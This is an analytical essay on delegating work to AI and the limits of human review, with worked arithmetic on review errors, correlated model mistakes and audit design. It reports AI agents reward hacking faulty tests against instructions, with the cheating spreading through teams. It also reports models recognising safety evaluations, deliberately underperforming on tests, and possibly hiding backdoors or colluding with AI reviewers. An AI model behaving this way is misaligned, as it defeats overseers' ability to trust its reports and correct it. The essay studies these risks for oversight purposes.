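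Auditors might go easy on a company that pays them or can withdraw their access, and few people have the expertise to do the audits. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the company doesn't choose the auditor. A mandate would also help with competitive pressure, since a company that paused its releases voluntarily could fall behind one that didn't.

Another worry is that engineers will be blamed for systems that nobody could have understood. Under the proposal, the company bears the consequences instead, and staff don't have to explain what nobody in the field can explain. This protects them from punishment, but an engineer whose answer delays a major release may still feel at risk.

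No AI company has tried the audits yet. If a pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding, the staff may have understood everything, or the auditors may have missed the gaps. The pilot could test the auditors by including some work that its authors had deliberately not read.

The most basic objection is that people may not need to understand the work if AI can check it better than they can. The researchers reply that nobody has shown AI review to be good enough, so companies should require human understanding until someone does. This burden of proof is sensible, but if AI research becomes too hard for any person to follow, companies will have to give up either the research or the rule.

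### Delegating according to the task

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind suggest an approach that depends more on the task and the delegate than on the delegator's own skill. They treat delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task, how much authority the delegate gets and who answers for the result. The delegator and the delegate can each be a person or an AI.

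Whether to delegate depends partly on how easily the delegator can verify the result. If a computer can check it, as with a formal proof, the delegator doesn't need to trust the delegate. In one Anthropic test of this kind, Claude is given a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. By April 2026 Claude had made the program about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. An overseer who couldn't have found any of these improvements can still run the checks and time the program.

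If the result is hard to verify, the delegator needs either a delegate she has good reason to trust or a lot of expensive supervision. The delegate's record therefore matters most when its work is hardest to check. Her trust should match what the delegate can do. She could do the task herself, use an agent whose abilities she knows fully, use one that has earned her trust, or take a chance on a new one.

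The stakes matter too, including whether anyone can undo a mistake. An agent that drafts a bad email does little harm until someone sends it, but one that deletes a database may do permanent damage. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter limits on authority for tasks that are hard to reverse. They also note that for some high-stakes work, monitoring an AI could cost so much that a human delegate would be cheaper.

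AI agents can also pass work on to other agents, which creates a further problem. People in organisations carry out many instructions without thinking, as long as the instructions seem to be part of their job. Management theorists call this range the "zone of indifference". AI agents have one too, since they generally do whatever their training and instructions don't forbid.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to remove duplicate examples from a dataset. The agent tells a second agent to remove "near-duplicates", and the second tells a third to remove anything "too similar". The third deletes most of the Welsh examples because they all come from the same few government websites, and the researcher ends up with a model that is bad at Welsh. None of the instructions looked harmful, and each agent did roughly what it was told.

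Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an instruction that is permitted but ambiguous in context, or to ask a person about it. They point out that agents may not do this readily, because models tend to agree with whoever is instructing them. Someone would also have to answer all the questions. Tomašev and colleagues think researchers still need to establish how many agents one person can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes.

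This approach would allow much more delegation than a competence rule. But open-ended research, which AI companies increasingly delegate, is one of its examples of work that is hard to verify. For such research, the companies would need to rely on the delegate's record or have another AI check the work.

### Mistakes that models share

Anthropic already has a version of Claude read every proposed change to its code. The company tested this reviewer on past incidents and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind failures of its claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the result is useful. But Anthropic describes the code as the engineers' work, and a reviewer good at finding people's mistakes may be worse at finding Claude's.

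AI also decides how much people see. A monitoring system marks about 100,000 records of agents' work for closer inspection each week, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

A second model adds less than it seems to if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so some agreement is natural, even among people. But the more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

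These models are now old, so the exact figures may have changed, but the problem for track records remains. Suppose two reviewers have each missed one bug in ten. If they miss bugs independently, only one in a hundred gets past both. If they have the same blind spots, one in ten still does, and adding a third reviewer with those blind spots won't help. A company would need to know how often the reviewers fail together, which their separate records don't show. It could find out by planting bugs in code that Claude wrote and seeing which ones each reviewer misses.

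### Cheating that spreads

An agent's track record from working alone may also not predict how it behaves in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In the first, agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to pass it, which its instructions forbade.

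When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round. They couldn't have been copying each other, because the shared record of teammates' work was still empty. The researchers traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When they gave this sentence to single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated.

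In later experiments with agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

If 16 agents work independently and each has a 7% chance of cheating, there is about a 69% chance that at least one cheats, though 7% might look acceptable to someone choosing a single delegate. In a team, the other agents may see the cheating. The experiments show that an agent's record depends on its instructions and the agents it works with. Changing one sentence of the instructions can make an old record misleading, much as replacing the model would. The experiments used a planted fault, so they don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary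 work.

This is also a problem for AI reviewers that work alongside the agents they check, because they read other agents' work and so see more cheating than most agents do. But the experiments tested agents that wrote code, and reviewers might respond differently.

### Records from tests the model may recognise

In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

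A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. If it also suspects a test during real work, like a waiter who thinks any customer could be a restaurant critic, its good behaviour might carry over. The danger is greatest when the model can tell tests from real work, because its test record would then show mainly how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

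A record can also make a model look less capable than it is. Tomašev and colleagues point to experiments in which models deliberately did worse on tests than they could have. An overseer who relied on those scores would underestimate what the model could do and so set the wrong level of supervision.

More realistic tests would help, since odd data or unconvincing responses from simulated tools can reveal to agents that they are being tested. Companies could also rely more on records of agents' real work. But someone has to judge whether that work was good, and in open-ended research this may take months and require people who still understand what the agents did.

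## What review costs and what it prevents, with numbers

Simple arithmetic shows that critics and defenders of competence rules are both only partly right. Critics say the rules limit how useful AI can be, while defenders say the rules keep AI safe because a competent person reviews its work.

### What each rule permits

Suppose an office has 100 different tasks, ranked from easiest to hardest. The overseer can do the easiest 50 and check the easiest 70, and an AI system can do the easiest 90.

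| The overseer may delegate | Tasks the AI may do | Tasks the office gains |
|---|---|---|
| Only what she can perform | 50 | 0 |
| Only what she can check | 70 | 20 |
| Whatever the AI does reliably | 90 | 40 |

The last row applies only if somebody knows which 90 tasks the AI can do. If the overseer delegates all 30 tasks she can't check, she gets 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and can't tell which are which.

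Because AI abilities are uneven, the AI's ten failures might also be among the easy tasks. The overseer could then do those ten herself, so the office would still finish 70 tasks under the checking rule and all 100 under the loosest one. If the ten failures are among the 20 tasks she can check but not perform, the office finishes only 60 under the checking rule. It finishes 50 under the competence rule in every case.

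### Speed has value too

Under the competence rule, the overseer can still use AI to do her 50 kinds of task faster and more often. If AI let her finish ten times as many wills or tax returns, most clients would see some use in it. How much faster she can work depends largely on how long she spends on review.

At OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured how long review takes, using 220 tasks that experienced professionals had drawn from their own work. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional. But if she reviews each attempt, and does the task herself whenever the AI's version is worse than a professional's, she works only 1.12 times as fast as she would without AI. If she lets the model try again until she is satisfied, she works 1.39 times as fast.

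These figures are pessimistic because GPT-5 is now an old model and because many of the attempts that lost to a professional's work were still usable. Other experts rated about 29% of those losing attempts as bad or catastrophic, and a professional who redid only the bad or catastrophic ones would work about 2.2 times as fast.

Even if the model were perfect, the overseer would still have to review its work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that review time alone limits the gain, here to 404/109, or about 3.7. In the time that 50 such tasks take by hand, she could finish at most about 185. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the same argument about the whole economy. They expect AI's output to grow exponentially while people's capacity to verify it limits the value they get. So when a rule lets people delegate whatever they have the skill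 to check, their time still limits how much they can delegate.

### When review adds errors

Whether review makes the work safer depends on four numbers:

- e is the share of the AI's work that is wrong.
- c is the share of wrong work that the overseer catches.
- f is the share of right work that she refuses by mistake, or her false-rejection rate.
- h is the share of redone work that she gets wrong.

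Suppose she reviews everything and redoes whatever she refuses. She catches ec of the AI's errors but gets some of them wrong again, so she prevents ec(1 − h). She also refuses (1 − e)f of the work although it was right, and spoils a share h of that. Review therefore lowers the total number of errors only if

ec(1 − h) > (1 − e)fh

The table applies this to two batches of 1,000 tasks, with f and h both at 10%.

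| | AI wrong on 5%, overseer catches 60% | AI wrong on 1%, overseer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 50 | 10 |
| AI errors she misses | 20 | 7 |
| AI errors she catches but redoes wrongly | 3 | 0.3 |
| Right answers she refuses and redoes wrongly | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Errors after review | 32.5 | 17.2 |

Review removes about a third of the weaker AI's errors, but with the better AI it adds more errors than it removes. Even an overseer who caught all ten of the better AI's errors would leave 10.9. With f and h at 10%, no overseer can lower the total once the AI is wrong less than about 1.1% of the time. To lower it, she would have to refuse less of the right work. If she catches 30% of the errors, review helps only if she refuses less than 2.7% of the right answers.

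The overseer's ability to do the task matters here mainly because it keeps h low. If the overseer of the weaker AI got half of her redone work wrong, review would raise the number of errors from 50 to 82.5. But she could instead pass the work she rejects to someone who does it well, as a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist.

The formula simplifies real review in ways that could change the result. An overseer who compares her own answer with the AI's before replacing it would replace fewer correct answers with wrong ones. But the tasks the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average, so she may get more of those wrong too.

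### Rarer errors are harder to catch

In the second batch, the overseer is assumed to catch a smaller share of a better AI's errors. A face recognition study supports this assumption. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each person saw twelve pairs, nine of which showed different people whom commercial software had wrongly matched. People missed 8.5% of the false matches when the software was on a fairly loose setting, and 21% when it was on a strict setting that allows at most one false match in 100,000 comparisons. The strict setting produces fewer false matches, but the people in them look more alike.

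The participants also failed to accept a third of the true matches. If f is 33%, c is 79% and h is 10%, review lowers the total only when more than about 4.4% of the software's matches are false. The real f is probably lower, since the researchers chose the true matches that the software scored lowest, and showing people mostly false matches may have made them suspicious. But the real c may be lower too, because in real use people see the software's verdict, which can sway them, and the participants didn't. Edakoth and colleagues see the results as a case for human review, because even untrained people caught about 80% of the hardest false matches.

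*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites earlier research in which human inspectors disproportionately missed rare targets. It adds that a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors if the volume of work grows. If an agency's error rate halves while AI triples the number of applications, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

Better displays may not help people catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked records of AI agents' work missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Adding a critic, as in debate, looks more promising because it can reduce false acceptances without raising false rejections much.

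### How much checking is worthwhile

Lijo works out when checking stops being worth the time. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, and wastes ten hours if nobody finds it. Checking then saves time only if the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that level, a worker who checks only as long as doing so saves time lets through errors at a rate of 0.85%. A better AI shortens her checking, but her finished work contains just as many errors until the AI is good enough for her to skip checking altogether.

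To stop reviewing, she needs to know that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%. She would have to check about 352 pieces of the same kind of work and find no errors to be 95% confident of that.

Overrating the AI can cause more damage than the skipped checking saves. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that could look up the figures in financial briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. Human reviewers might react differently.

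Overseers are likely to overrate an AI if they judge it by work that a reviewer has already corrected. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If an AI is right 67% of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, the corrected work is right 90% of the time. A manager who sees only the corrected work may conclude that the AI needs less review.

Azevedo also gives a formula for the share of work a reviewer must check to reach a target error rate. For the weaker AI in the table, it implies that reviewing two thirds of the work would cut the error rate from 5% to 3%. But the formula leaves out false rejections and assumes that the reviewer corrects every error she catches. If she wrongly rejects 10% of the correct work (f) and makes errors in 10% of the work she redoes (h), reviewing everything still leaves an error rate of 3.25%.

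### Disasters and sabotage

The best defence of review is that an error count gives a misspelt name the same weight as a fatal overdose. Suppose one in ten of the better AI's errors does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. *GDPval* suggests that one in ten is plausible. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, which is roughly a tenth of those they considered unfit for use. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time saved leave out the harm from such mistakes.

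The better AI's ten errors now do as much harm as 109 ordinary ones. Suppose the overseer still catches 30% of the ordinary errors, and that her own mistakes are all ordinary. After review, there are about 16.5 ordinary errors, including her own, and each disaster she misses does as much harm as another 100. Review reduces the total harm if she catches at least 7.5% of the disasters. If she catches 30% of them, the total falls from the equivalent of 109 ordinary errors to about 86.

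This result depends on her mistakes being milder than the AI's. If one in ten of hers also does 100 times as much harm, her mistakes are as harmful on average as the AI's, and review raises the total harm from 109 to about 187. This is a realistic worry in medicine, where a doctor who overrules a correct dose can kill the patient.

An engineer's mistakes are more likely to be milder than the AI's when the AI's faults are deliberate. If she rewrites some code by hand, she may add bugs, but she is unlikely to add a backdoor. She may also be the only one who can stop such a fault, since a second AI could have the same blind spots as the first or collude with it.

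An AI hiding a fault will put it where she is least likely to look, so her chance of finding it may be below 7.5%. But finding even one fault could lead the company to withdraw the model, which would prevent all its later faults. If she has an independent 7.5% chance of finding each fault, she has about a 54% chance of finding at least one of ten. If the AI hides all ten with the same trick and she doesn't know that trick, she may miss them all.

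American negligence law makes a similar comparison. Courts often use a test that requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the burden "effectively approaches infinity" when a hospital uses an AI precisely because it detects patterns that doctors can't see. The test then can't require the doctors to check it, however bad the possible harm. Htin would instead require developers to make systems that people can oversee, and hospitals to train staff for the ways those systems fail.

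### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread). But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Leaving out the experiments with unusual results shrinks this deficit to 0.20. The clinical trials described earlier fit the same pattern.

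The results varied widely, and the experiments covered many ways of working with AI besides review. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. A model from another company rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes, but by the usual statistical standard, as many as 10% of all the papers could still contain one.

The same team's 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, suggests when combining a person with an AI helps. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), person-AI combinations beat the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. The break-even formula suggests a similar pattern, because a person who is worse than the AI spoils more right answers and has fewer errors to catch.

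Averaging separate judgments doesn't always help either. In a forecasting tournament on new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human's predictions with the best model's did no better than the model alone. The result might have been different if the human and the model had discussed their predictions.

The main reply to these findings is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants were told the correct answers in only ten. When people received the AI's explanations and were also told the correct answers, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations alone, it fell short by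 0.31. The first estimate could be due to chance, and none of the studies varied the feedback experimentally. If the effect is real, it would help only overseers who later find out whether they were right.

*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI did different parts of the work. This comparison was exploratory, but the result makes sense. In the office with 100 tasks, the overseer adds more by doing the ten the AI can't do than by redoing tasks the AI does better.

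### Workers who check badly

Averages also hide differences between overseers. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task and how reliably they catch errors for a given effort. Each chooses the option that best balances her chance of success against her effort.

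In the paper's main illustration, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. When she delegates the task and redoes the work where she catches errors, the results are better than her own only if she catches more than about 38% of the AI's errors. But delegating saves her effort, so she may do it even if she catches fewer. Her employer, who usually loses more from a failure than she does, then gets worse work than before. A rule requiring a competent overseer wouldn't prevent this, because she is better at the task than the AI.

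The model predicts sudden changes in behaviour. Each task a worker delegates brings her the same net gain or loss, so she delegates either everything or nothing. Of two workers who are almost equally good at checking, one may therefore delegate everything and the other nothing. A better AI can make the results worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who is very bad at checking may stop doing the task herself and pass on its answers unread, which lowers her success rate from 75% to 70%.

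Huang and colleagues' formula for success leaves out the possibility that a worker rejects a right answer, so real workers may do worse than it predicts. The researchers also fitted the model to one clinician's readings of chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases completely right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14. The readings took about a third less time with the AI. The differences in accuracy could easily be chance, but this is the trade the model describes, in which the worker saves time and the employer may get worse results.

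### Trading ability against values

So far the AI's errors have mostly been honest mistakes, but an AI may also have slightly different goals from its overseer. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that delegating to such an AI can still be rational. People already delegate to financial advisers, who charge fees their clients would rather not pay.

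In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one of the values that the box doesn't contain. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob values whatever is in the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, so he sometimes opens it when she would be better off leaving it closed, and sometimes leaves it closed when she would be better off opening it. His choices earn her only 1.92, less than the 2 she gets without him. If his values were a little closer to hers, she would do better by letting him decide.

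An agent can also be worth using because it can do things the principal can't, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five, and two of Bob's are especially good. With sensible choices, an average box is worth 0.67 to Alice and 1.9 to Bob, so she should delegate to him even if he keeps 1 for himself. A competence rule forbids this kind of delegation because it limits Alice to the boxes she could have opened herself.

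The argument has limits, some of which Herrmann and colleagues prove or point out. A person would be willing to delegate *every* decision to an agent only if its values matched their own almost perfectly. Greater reach can also make things much worse, because it gives the agent access to worse options as well as better ones. And Alice knows roughly how far Bob's values differ from hers, but nobody knows this about an AI with the same confidence.

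Whether delegating to an AI is worthwhile depends heavily on how much harm it could do. Over 1,000 tasks, an AI that is wrong 1% of the time makes 90 fewer errors than a person who is wrong 10% of the time. But the AI's values might lead it to cause a disaster during those tasks. If the disaster would do as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, delegating is worthwhile if the chance of it is below 90%. If it would do as much harm as a million, the chance must be below about 1 in 11,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is that low would take about 33,000 batches of 1,000 tasks without a disaster, and even that would be weak evidence if the AI behaved well only because it recognised the test.

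The person who delegates may also not be the one harmed. Catalini and colleagues warn that companies can gain by using AI systems they haven't verified while others bear much of the risk. A company that counts only its own losses might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster, when the people it would harm would have refused that risk.
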